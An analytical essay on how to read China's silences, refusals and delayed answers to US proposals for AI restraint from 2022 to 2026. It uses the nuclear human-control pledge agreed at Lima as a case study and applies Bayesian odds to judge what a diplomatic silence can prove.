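# How to interpret China's non-response to US proposals for AI restraint

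## US offers of AI restraint and the forms a Chinese non-response takes

Since 2022 the United States government has several times proposed limits on dangerous uses of artificial intelligence (AI), or joint measures against its risks, and asked China to take part. China has agreed to some of these proposals, in one case after about two years. In other cases it has given no public answer, has not signed, or has changed the subject. American officials and analysts then have to decide what the non-response means, which is difficult because it can have quite different causes. If the US government is convinced that China will accept no limits, it has little reason to keep proposing them, but if it sees only a slow bureaucracy, it will ask again.

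### What counts as an offer

A restraint initiative is a pledge, proposal or invitation by which the US government tries to limit a dangerous development or use of AI, or to reduce AI risks jointly with China. In some initiatives, the US makes a unilateral pledge and invites others to follow, as it did with its 2022 commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. China can match such a pledge at any time by issuing its own statement, without negotiation, so there is no deadline after which it has clearly failed to respond in kind.

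A multilateral declaration, by contrast, has a text and a public list of endorsers. In February 2023 the State Department launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than fifty governments endorsed it, but China did not. A bilateral proposal goes directly to Chinese officials and takes effect only if they agree. The incident channel, a line for the two governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents, began as such a proposal in September 2026.

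Appeals by American companies fall outside the definition, even when they sound like offers. Over the weekend of 12 September 2026, the heads of three leading US developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, called on AI companies to slow their work on the most advanced models. Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that President Donald Trump played down the calls that Sunday and said "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked about an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition".

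Amodei cannot commit the United States to anything, and the president, who could have taken up his appeal, had just dismissed it. China therefore had no American offer to slow down, conditional or otherwise, that it could match or refuse. A reader in Beijing would also have seen that the essay combined its plea for cooperation with a call to hold China back. Amodei urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, on the ground that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.

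A company can offer to restrain only its own conduct, and another company is best placed to reciprocate. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that his firm had slowed its development before and would do so again. A Chinese laboratory could respond with a similar commitment. If none does, that is evidence about Chinese laboratories, and only indirectly about the Chinese state.

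Whether a proposal is a US offer or only an appeal depends on who makes it. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a notification mechanism to He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier. That counts as an offer because Bessent was negotiating for the government, whereas Amodei was making an appeal when he asked the Security Council for a similar global alert system on 23 September. Trump's statements that week made the US position unclear. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and on 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". A reasonable rule is to count an initiative once an official with authority to negotiate puts it to China, and to record any contradiction from the president beside it. A Chinese official who hesitates over such an offer may only be waiting to learn whether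 the president supports it.

### Six forms of non-response

A non-response is the absence of a matching Chinese commitment. It can take several forms, the simplest of which is silence. Bessent made his proposal on 20 September, and the next day Stanciuc (2026) observed in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Chinese readout (the government's published summary of the meeting) listed AI among the topics but left out the American proposal. Beijing was open about having discussed AI, which the state news agency Xinhua put in the headline of *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), but it did not give its view of the offer.

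A delayed response looks the same as silence until the commitment comes. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue, and Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks. They took place in New York about eighteen weeks later. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 newsletter by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, the Chinese side had never confirmed Bessent's forecast, so it is uncertain how much of the wait was Chinese delay.

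China refused to sign the 2023 declaration on military AI. Governments seldom announce such refusals, so observers infer them from the list of signatories.

One form of non-response is a counter-proposal, in which Beijing puts forward its own plan. In July 2026 China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. None of the large Western democracies is among its 29 members, and Beijing presented it to poorer countries as a way to share AI, as Roytburg reported. The organisation is a counter-proposal only in a loose sense, because it offers governments an alternative but is not a reply to any particular American text.

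One form of non-response is to change the subject. Guo did this in his reply to the chief executives, although they were not making a government offer. The question was about slowing down, but in the version in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), he spoke of the "open and inclusive development" of AI for everyone.

In the last form, the lapsed dialogue, China takes part in talks that then stop. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk, but their governments held no further formal talks on the subject for two years.

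Some of these forms are much more informative than others. Silence is easy for Beijing to maintain and can end on any day, so in the first week after a proposal, one would expect it whether the government means to accept, means to refuse, or has not yet read the proposal. A refusal to sign is more informative because the text is public, the date is known, and an analyst can compare the document with others that China did sign, such as the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which it joined at a British-hosted summit in November 2023. A counter-proposal is probably the most informative, because an analyst can check which American concerns it addresses and which it omits.

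Either side can let a dialogue lapse. In Geneva, the American delegation complained about misuse of AI "including by the PRC", according to the White House readout, and eight months later the United States had a new president. The lapse alone therefore doesn't show which side ended the talks.

It is easy to read too much into a change of subject, because Chinese spokesmen use the same formulas whatever their government has decided. On 28 September 2026, two days after China publicly accepted the incident channel, a foreign journalist suggested to Guo that it looked more like the narrow American approach than the broad multilateral one China had favoured, and asked whether China was changing its position. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the briefing, Guo said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was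 willing to keep talking to the United States. Many listeners would have taken the same answer as a polite refusal if he had given it a week earlier, before China accepted the channel.

### How Beijing makes its positions public

Chinese positions reach outsiders through a few kinds of statement, which commit the state to different degrees. Leaders' own statements carry the most weight. Standing beside Trump at the White House on 24 September, President Xi Jinping said that the two countries should keep the development of AI "always under human control", which commits China to a principle but to no particular measure. Next come the short, selective readouts that Xinhua publishes after meetings of any importance. After a summit there may also be a list of outcomes, such as the eight points in CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), the seventh of which is the AI dialogue and the incident channel.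 Such a list is normally the closest thing to a matching commitment that outsiders see.

Foreign Ministry spokesmen hold regular briefings, where they mostly respond to journalists' questions. Other ministries hold press conferences too. The commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that the first AI dialogue had taken place, so anyone who searches only the Foreign Ministry's transcripts may miss an official Chinese statement and report finding nothing.

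Several Chinese scholars work at institutes close to the government. They inform policy but do not speak for the state, and their writing shows which ideas are in circulation. On 12 May 2026 Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University recommended, among other narrow measures, "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents", four months before Bessent proposed such a mechanism. Two days later Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also favoured incident reporting, on condition that it was reciprocal, and warned that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into rules that the United States alone had defined. Someone who read both in May would have known that an incident channel had supporters in China and roughly what the objections would be, but not whether the leadership would agree. Editorials in state-run newspapers are not diplomatic replies either, including the one in which the Global Times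 dismissed Amodei's essay.

### No public answer and no answer

All of these outlets show what Beijing has chosen to publish, but it can answer in private well before that. The week the incident channel was announced illustrates this. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House announced the dialogue and the channel. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), a news report written soon afterwards, noted that Beijing had not immediately commented. Xinhua published the confirmation on Saturday in a short item, *Urgent* (2026).

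*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts one after the other, and they match almost word for word. The main differences are that the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI", and promised the next exchange "by" November where the Chinese text has "in" November. The match is too close to be an accident, so Chinese negotiators had very likely agreed to the wording before the White House released it, when Beijing had still said nothing publicly.

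American accounts of what China has agreed to are a poor substitute for a Chinese text. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese documents kept the ordinary term, "artificial intelligence". Trump wrote on 24 September that China also wanted to leave AI where it was, but hours later Xi called for managing it.

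The most recent case followed the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Xinhua readout, reproduced by Xiong (2026) in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, has Xi calling for AI that "always remains under human control" but doesn't mention military decisions. Xi may have agreed in the room and preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have heard the general phrase and applied it to the military himself. Until a Chinese text appears, it is safer to record this case as "no public commitment" than to make the stronger finding of "no commitment".

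Public agreement can also leave important details unsettled. Berkowitz pointed out that neither government had specified which incidents would call for using the channel. On 10 November, Bessent was still describing a direct alert channel as something the coming dialogue in Shenzhen would create, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

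### Timeline, 2022 to December 2026

- 2022: The United States, Britain and France commit to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- February 2023: The United States launches its declaration on military AI, which China does not endorse.
- November 2023: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi, meeting at Woodside, California, agree that government experts should discuss AI risks.
- 14 May 2024: US and Chinese delegations discuss AI risk in Geneva, and no second round follows.
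- November 2024: Biden and Xi affirm that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.
- May 2026: Trump visits Beijing, and the two governments agree to start an AI dialogue.
- 20 September 2026: Bessent proposes mutual warnings of serious AI incidents, and Beijing does not say whether it accepts.
- 25–26 September 2026: Washington, then Beijing, announces the AI dialogue and the incident channel.
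- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, and the two governments give different accounts of what they agreed on military AI.
- Mid-December 2026: Trump and Xi plan to meet again, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Five explanations

Analysts can account for a non-response in five main ways.

- Slow and divided decision-making: several Chinese bodies share responsibility for AI (six sent officials to Geneva), and they need a long time to settle an answer even when none of them objects.
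- Face: Chinese leaders may accept the substance of a proposal and still avoid a public yes, because it would make them appear to yield, to follow or to take a lecture from Washington.
- Doubt about US motives: Chinese officials may suspect that the United States wants to slow China down and is using safety as the reason.
- A different reading of the risk: Chinese officials may worry about AI in earnest but fear other dangers, or prefer other remedies, than the ones in the American proposal.
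- Insincerity: the Chinese government may profess concern about AI risk while intending to accept no real limit, or to break any that it accepts.

Several of these explanations can apply to the same non-response. A ministry that doubts American motives can delay a proposal that another ministry would have approved, and from Washington this looks like bureaucratic slowness.

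## The pledge on human control of nuclear weapons, 2022 to 2024

In one case, a long Chinese non-response ended in agreement. In 2022, the United States promised to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. China did not match the promise, join two multilateral texts or take up a public request. In November 2024, Xi and Biden jointly affirmed the principle.

### From a US pledge to a proposed norm

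On 29 July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They made the promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), which they submitted to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The word "informing" makes the promise broad. Software that reads sensor data and warns a president of an incoming attack informs the decision, so a human has to be involved at that stage too.

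In October the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) repeated the promise, this time as a commitment to keep a human "in the loop". The sentence doesn't mention AI and appears among safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launch. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* explains that, in Pentagon usage, a human is in the loop if a weapon needs an operator to select the target and authorise the attack, and "on the loop" if the operator can only step in to stop the attack.

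Neither document was easy for Beijing to endorse. The working paper condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the Pentagon's review described China as the main challenge for US defence planning. But China could have made the same promise in its own words. In January 2022 it had joined the other nuclear powers that the NPT recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain and France) in affirming that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

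The State Department then proposed the pledge as a rule for all states. Its Political Declaration of February 2023 repeated the 2022 wording after the words "States should", the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* reported. In a speech that June, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced that the White House would seek a global accord against letting AI authorise nuclear use without a human, according to the Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*.

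By November 2023 the declaration no longer contained the nuclear clause. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* quotes the official reason, which Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, gave in a speech at the United Nations. She said that consultations had shown that AI and nuclear weapons needed much more discussion, and that the United States had removed the clause "so that it did not become a stumbling block for States to endorse."

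Jenkins's explanation suggests that several governments had trouble with the clause, but she named none, and it is not known which ones or why. By 1 November, 32 states had endorsed the revised text, which omitted the clause (Lieber Institute, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, 2023). China was not among them (InnovationAus, *Australia joins US-led push for military AI norms*), so the nuclear clause cannot have been its only objection to the American declaration.

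### Woodside and the public request

Before Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that they were about to pledge a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads. Experts thought this would be easy to agree on, and one said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree."

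The presidents did not agree on it or set up formal talks on the subject. According to a New York Times report that Lawfare cites, Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep talking with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official.

On 2 May 2024 the United States publicly asked China and Russia to commit to human control of nuclear weapons. Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said in an online briefing that the United States, France and Britain had made that commitment. The Japan Times quoted him as saying, "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation." He called such a declaration "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour", according to Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms*.

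This was a very small request, since China had no text to negotiate or sign. The Geneva talks followed twelve days later, but Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* that the talks are not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions. China made no matching statement that summer.

### The refusal in Seoul and how observers read it

On 10 September 2024, delegates at a summit in Seoul on responsible military use of AI adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". It contained the broad 2022 wording, including "informing and executing". China took part in the summit but did not sign the blueprint.

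AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) shows how the news reached most readers. The headline is correct that China did not sign, but it suggests that China wanted to let AI launch nuclear weapons, and nobody had evidence for that. The Chinese embassy in Seoul had not answered AFP's request for comment.

GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* linked the refusal to an earlier White House disclosure that China would not commit itself to human control. But the article also reported that only 60 of the 100 countries present had adopted the text, which makes a refusal fairly ordinary. Experts told the outlet that China had already signalled to the UN that powerful weapons systems should stay under human control, while avoiding "official and direct pronouncements". That describes a government that accepts the principle but is reluctant to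 be held to it in public, which fits the outcome much better than the headlines do.

### Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, 198 days after Dean's request and 67 days after the Seoul summit. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). MPR News reported in *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) that China had never said this before. GZERO Media, which had reported the noncommitment in September, ran the headline *China says no to AI-powered nukes* and called the agreement "a big victory" for Biden.

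An analyst who gave China six months to answer Dean would have recorded a refusal two weeks before the answer came. The answer came 841 days after the working paper of July 2022.

China also published the commitment, both in the Chinese-language readout by the Xinhua reporters Han and Yang and in the English version in the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024). *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a separate short item from Xinhua, states that humans should have control "instead of AI", which the American sentence only implies.

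Beijing very probably kept the nuclear sentence on purpose, since it cut the sentences around it. In the White House version, the leaders also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and stressed the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese readout has neither passage, only a general line on cooperation and AI "for good".

The sentence Xi accepted in Lima is also narrower than the one China had declined to sign in Seoul. It covers only the nuclear decision itself, while the Seoul text covers every action critical to "informing and executing" that decision. A military that let AI analyse its early-warning data, with no human checking the result, would break the Seoul text but could still claim to respect the Lima one. China's view of the substance may therefore have stayed the same between September and November, while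 the wording, the setting, or its willingness to speak changed.

### Explanations for the refusal

Lawfare's article appeared soon after the Woodside summit and tried to explain why Biden had secured so little. Its explanations can now be compared with what happened a year later.

One explanation is that the two governments had hardly talked about military AI before, so even a non-binding statement was too ambitious. The article's forecast that agreement would take "a lot more talking" and perhaps "a while" has held up well. Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the one-sentence statement took more than a year to negotiate.

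If that is right, the talks began no later than Woodside, and Chinese diplomats were already discussing the same principle with Washington when Dean made his request and when China declined to sign in Seoul. Outsiders could not have known this. The journalist Michael Sheridan, a biographer of Xi, wrote after Lima in CEPA's *China, the US, and Averting Nuclear Götterdämmerung*: "Who knew that the rivals were even on speaking terms concerning such things?" American officials who said that summer that China had refused to commit itself were still correct, because Beijing had not yet agreed to anything.

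Another explanation is that the United States had already bound itself in 2022, so China could gain no further American restraint by joining in. There is some logic in this, but Xi agreed in Lima even though the United States offered no new nuclear restraint there, at least none that appears in the readouts. Either the lack of a further American concession was a weak obstacle from the start, or something else made up for it. That could have been the narrower wording, or the two governments' co-sponsorship of each other's UN resolutions on AI in the meantime. Both readouts mention the co-sponsorship, but nothing shows that it was traded for the Lima agreement.

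Lawfare also suggests that China may have valued the idea less because Washington proposed it, an effect psychologists call reactive devaluation. The two presidents spoke jointly in Lima, which may have reduced this effect.

The article's last point is that trust was low and verification very hard. Both were still true in November 2024. The Lima statement has no verification provisions, so China and the United States evidently did not need to solve the verification problem to make it, though they would have to solve it before either could rely on the other's word.

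### Why Beijing moved

In Lima, on the day of the agreement, a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had refused in Seoul and asked how its position had changed. "I can't speak to their decision-making," he replied, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). When pressed on whether the Chinese had changed their position, he said that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now, and left the reporters "to fill in the gaps."

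Sullivan gives more detail in his later article, but mainly about why China hesitated. He writes that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing with Washington would show a difference between China and Russia. Sullivan led the American effort, so his account deserves weight, but he has reason to stress how hard it was. His account explains China's delay better than its change of position. China was still Russia's partner in November 2024, and Sullivan doesn't say why Xi was then willing to let the difference show.

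Sheridan argues that talk in Moscow of using tactical nuclear weapons had alarmed the Chinese leadership and made it readier to discuss nuclear risk with the West. He points out that Xi responded when Biden asked him in late 2022 to warn Vladimir Putin against nuclear use in Ukraine, and that China made sure the communiqué of its May 2024 summit with Russia repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won. This makes it plausible that Xi cared about the subject, but it does little to explain the pledge's timing, because Sheridan himself dates the alarm to 2022, before any of the refusals.

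Timing may have mattered more. The Lima meeting was Biden's last with Xi as president, and so the last chance to finish a text that the two sides had discussed for a year. Xi was also addressing the next administration, and said China was ready to work with it. Sullivan admitted that Trump's team had given no assurance that it would honour the agreement. This evidence is circumstantial, and no Chinese participant is quoted in support of it.

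The United States did not visibly relax its export controls on advanced chips in exchange for the agreement. Xi attacked the controls at the same meeting, Biden defended them, and Sullivan said that the outgoing team would urge its successors to keep them. The agreement also did not depend on better relations over nuclear arms in general. Renshaw and Hunnicutt note that the two countries' official arms talks, which briefly resumed in November 2023, had since stalled.

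### A cheap promise

This case may be weak evidence about others, because China gave up very little by making the pledge. Sullivan said in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons, so the pledge ruled out something that neither government was about to do. China also has an official policy of never using nuclear weapons first. A country that plans to fire only after an attack has less use for a machine that can launch within minutes, although US intelligence analysts doubt that the policy would hold in every crisis. If China did break the pledge, the United States would probably not be able to tell.

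Unlike the Lima pledge, a limit on training large models, or on military AI more broadly, would require China to give up something it wants, and Chinese officials could have better reasons to keep refusing. The Lima agreement is therefore weak evidence that China would accept such a limit. But the fact that the pledge required little sacrifice also counts against the harsher readings of the Seoul refusal. If China was willing to withhold for two years a promise that required it to give up so little, then its refusal to sign was a poor guide to what it intended to do with its weapons.

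This case proves that a Chinese refusal can be temporary, but it cannot show that refusals usually are. It is a single example, and people retell it because it ended in agreement. Even in this case, China accepted one statement but endorsed neither the Political Declaration nor the Seoul text.

### Since Lima

Both governments have since restated the principle without making it more precise. The Arms Control Association lists the statements up to July 2026. The US Congress wrote a version into the defence act for fiscal year 2025. The Trump administration, which had made no promises to Biden's team, told the NPT conference in May 2026 that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases", and kept the broad wording about "informing and executing" the president's decisions. China stated in a white paper on arms control in November 2025 that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human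 control. That passage is broader and vaguer than the Lima sentence because it doesn't single out nuclear weapons.

Russia, which Dean had addressed together with China, said in a statement for the 2026 conference that human judgement plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear affairs. China had gone on record well over a year earlier, without waiting for Russia.

As of July 2026, the nuclear powers had not agreed on definitions and were holding no active talks on how to put the principle into practice. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* sets out minimum requirements for doing so. Decision-makers would have to know when AI had produced an assessment, be able to question it, and have the time and authority to disregard it. These requirements concern AI's role in informing decisions, which Biden and Xi did not address in Lima.

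At a summit on military AI in 2026, the United States and China both declined to sign the declaration, according to The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*. Washington had endorsed a more modest text at an earlier summit. The Trump administration reaffirmed human control of nuclear weapons in the same year, so its refusal to sign did not mean that it had given up the principle. China's refusal in 2024 should not by itself be taken as a rejection of the principle either.

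Xi, Putin and Trump had the most recent opportunity to go further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but do not mention AI or human control. If Beijing confirmed what Bessent told CNBC the next day, as reported by AsiaOne, China and the United States would have extended the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to major military operations.

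## How much a silence can prove

Analysts had to judge China's refusal to sign in Seoul without knowing that the Lima agreement would follow. A non-response is evidence of insincerity only to the extent that an insincere government is more likely than a sincere one to stay silent. Analysts must estimate how much more likely it is, but they can then use simple arithmetic to work out how much the silence should change their belief.

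### The odds formula

The arithmetic comes from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. Applied to silence, it is:

posterior odds of insincerity = prior odds of insincerity × P(silence | insincere) / P(silence | sincere)

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% means odds of 1 and 75% means odds of 3. The prior odds are the analyst's odds before the silence, and the posterior odds are what they should be after it. China is sincere, in the sense used here, if it would keep any real limit it accepted. The likelihood ratio is the probability that China would stay silent if it were insincere, P(silence | insincere), divided by the probability that it would stay silent if it were sincere, P(silence | sincere). Silence makes insincerity more probable if the ratio is above 1, makes it less probable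 if the ratio is below 1, and changes nothing if the ratio is exactly 1.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% probability that China is insincere, and thinks that an insincere China would stay silent with probability 0.9 and a sincere China with probability 0.6. These numbers, like all those below, are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, so the odds of insincerity rise from 1 to 1.5 and the probability from 50% to 60%. The probability rises by only ten points, even though the analyst was nearly certain that an insincere government would stay silent, because a sincere government often would too.

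Some silences carry no information. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) uses the example of Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot, which orbits the sun and is too small to detect from Earth. Nobody would have seen the teapot even if it existed, so the lack of sightings is equally likely either way, and the ratio is 1. By contrast, if someone accuses a partner of an affair and the partner says nothing, the silence suggests guilt, because a faithful partner would normally deny it. China's silence in the first few days after a proposal is almost as uninformative as the lack of teapot sightings.

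The same reasoning applies when Beijing replies but talks about something else. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) reports an experiment in which 95 students read a reference for a boy applying to study mathematics. For some of them, the reference praised only his punctuality and neat appearance. These students thought less of his application if the reference came from his maths teacher, who would surely have mentioned any talent for maths. The same words had no reliable effect if they came from a tutor who saw him once a term.

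If both governments discussed a proposal and the official list of summit outcomes omits it, we can infer something from the omission. We can infer less when a Foreign Ministry spokesman leaves a proposal out of a reply made up of stock phrases.

### "Sincere" covers several explanations

The figure of 0.6 combines several possibilities. A sincere China might be slow, worried about losing face, doubtful of American motives or more afraid of other dangers, and the probability of silence would be different in each case. For this reason, *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017), a guide to applying Bayes' rule to single historical cases, recommends comparing specific rival hypotheses instead of one hypothesis and its negation.

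We can see why by splitting the sincere half of the analyst's belief into two equal parts. In one, China is ready to agree and would stay silent with probability 0.3. In the other, China doubts American motives and would stay silent with probability 0.9. The average is still 0.6, so the probability of insincerity still rises to 60%. But the probability that China is ready to agree falls from 25% to 10%, while the probability that it is sincere but doubtful rises from 25% to 30%. Insincerity is twice as probable as sincere doubt both before and after the silence. The analyst has learned that China is probably not ready to agree, but nothing about whether the reason is doubt or bad faith.

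This also explains why later silences can be weaker evidence than early ones. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, which draws on CIA experiments with the rule, describes a large country massing troops on a small neighbour's border. After weeks of threats, analysts think that if no invasion is coming, the large country must be applying heavy pressure short of war. Troop movements are almost as likely in that case as before an invasion, so they barely change the odds. Likewise, an analyst who already believes that Beijing distrusts Washington should expect more silence even from a sincere China, and should learn little from it.

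### Silence over time

Two years of silence is stronger evidence of insincerity than two weeks, and a simple model shows how much stronger. The model assumes that a sincere government takes 12 months to answer on average, and that its chance of answering in the coming month is the same however long it has already waited. It also assumes that an insincere government never answers.

The probability that a sincere government is still silent after t months is then e^(−t/12), where e is a mathematical constant of about 2.718. For an insincere government the probability is 1. Dividing 1 by e^(−t/12) gives a likelihood ratio of e^(t/12). For an analyst who starts at 50%, the results are:

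| Months of silence | Chance that a sincere government is still silent | Likelihood ratio | Probability of insincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 1.09 | 52% |
| 6 | 61% | 1.65 | 62% |
| 12 | 37% | 2.72 | 73% |
| 24 | 14% | 7.4 | 88% |

Beijing took six days to publicly accept the incident channel. Under this model, six days of silence should have moved a 50% estimate by less than half a percentage point.

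People are bad at this kind of reasoning. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) asked students to estimate the chance that a late-night bus would still come as the wait went on. The bus had a 60% chance of still running and, if it was running, was equally likely to arrive at any point in the next half hour. After 25 minutes without a bus, the chance that one will come has fallen to 20%. None of the 61 students in the main study gave a correct set of numbers. Many kept the answer at 60% however long they waited, and many others subtracted ten points for every five minutes. An analyst of China can make either mistake, by leaving the odds of a reply unchanged through a long silence or by lowering them at a steady rate.

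The result in the table's last row depends heavily on the assumption that every sincere government eventually answers. A sincere government that doubts American motives might never answer. If half of all sincere governments would never answer, and the other half would answer at the rate above, the likelihood ratio after 24 months is only about 1.8, and the probability of insincerity is 64% instead of 88%. However long the silence lasts, the ratio can never exceed 2, which corresponds to a probability of 67%.

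The estimate also depends on when the analyst considers the silence to have begun. For the eve of the Lima meeting, the original model gives a 91% probability of insincerity if the silence began with the Western pledge of July 2022, but 63% if it began with Paul Dean's public request in May 2024. The later date is easier to defend, because the 2022 pledge contained no specific request to China.

Another problem with adding up the months of silence is that governments change their minds. Zlotnick's example is the Soviet assurance in the summer of 1962 that military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. By the autumn, that assurance was weaker evidence of current Soviet policy. Similarly, a Chinese silence from 2023 is mainly evidence about Chinese policy in 2023, and a new American president or a new proposal changes the decision Beijing faces.

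### Waiting for a summit

The constant rate does not fit China's known decisions on AI. China made its nuclear commitment when Xi met Biden, agreed to an AI dialogue when Trump visited Beijing, and accepted the incident channel around Xi's visit to Washington. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed at the Washington summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. Both governments evidently use such meetings to settle several matters at once.

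Suppose a sincere China answers only at summits, with a 50% chance at each one, and an insincere China never answers. Both are certain to be silent until a summit takes place, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 and the analyst's probability of insincerity stays at 50%, whether one month has passed or eleven. If a summit ends without an answer, the ratio rises to 2 and the probability to 67%. After a second such summit, the probability is 80%.

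Biden and Xi did not meet between Dean's request and Lima. Under this model, China's silence over those six months was no evidence of insincerity, whereas assuming a constant rate had put the probability of insincerity at 63%. The failure to agree at Woodside in November 2023 should have counted for more, because the two leaders had the opportunity to agree there.

*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* reports that the US and Chinese presidents planned four meetings in 2026, which is unusually many. If China left a proposal unanswered through all four, its silence would be much stronger evidence than an equally long silence in 2024.

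A summit is a fair test only if the proposal reached Chinese officials early enough for them to consider it, and Beijing may publish its answer a day or more after the summit ends. The Shenzhen summit has passed without a Chinese text confirming Bessent's account on military AI. That is some evidence, and the Miami meeting is the next test. But the pattern comes from only a few cases, and outsiders notice an answer given at a summit more easily than one officials give quietly between summits.

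### Several silences with one cause

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several non-responses is correct only if the silences are independent, meaning that, under either hypothesis, one silence does not make the next more likely. If they are independent, three silences with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 3.4, which would raise a 50% estimate to 77%.

Repeated silences are often not independent. Suppose the Chinese leadership has told its ministries to answer no American proposals until a trade dispute is over. After the first silence, the later ones are certain whether or not China is sincere, so they add no evidence, and the estimated probability that China is insincere should stay at 60%. Fairfield and Charman's general rule is that the analyst must ask how probable each new piece of evidence is under each hypothesis, given all the evidence already counted.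 If a sincere China that has been silent once would be silent each further time with probability 0.8, and an insincere one with probability 0.95, three silences together favor insincerity by a ratio of about 2.1, and the estimate rises to 68%.

In the Lima case, China may have both kept quiet after Dean's request and declined to sign in Seoul because it was still negotiating the Lima sentence with Washington. If so, an analyst who treated the two as independent evidence would have counted one unfinished negotiation twice.

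In *A Theorem for Prediction*, Zlotnick recommends merging items so closely linked that appraising them separately would be double counting. In his study of the Cuban missile crisis, he counted repeated broadcasts on one propaganda theme as a single item, and did the same with several reports of one event. By that rule, fifty newspaper articles about China's refusal in Seoul are one piece of evidence.

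### When silence counts against insincerity

I have assumed so far that an insincere government is more likely than a sincere one to stay silent. That is plausible when a proposal would impose a real limit, but it can be wrong when signing a pledge requires no sacrifice and nobody can check compliance. A government that means to break its promise may sign at once to get the credit, while one that takes its promises seriously may want to study the wording first.

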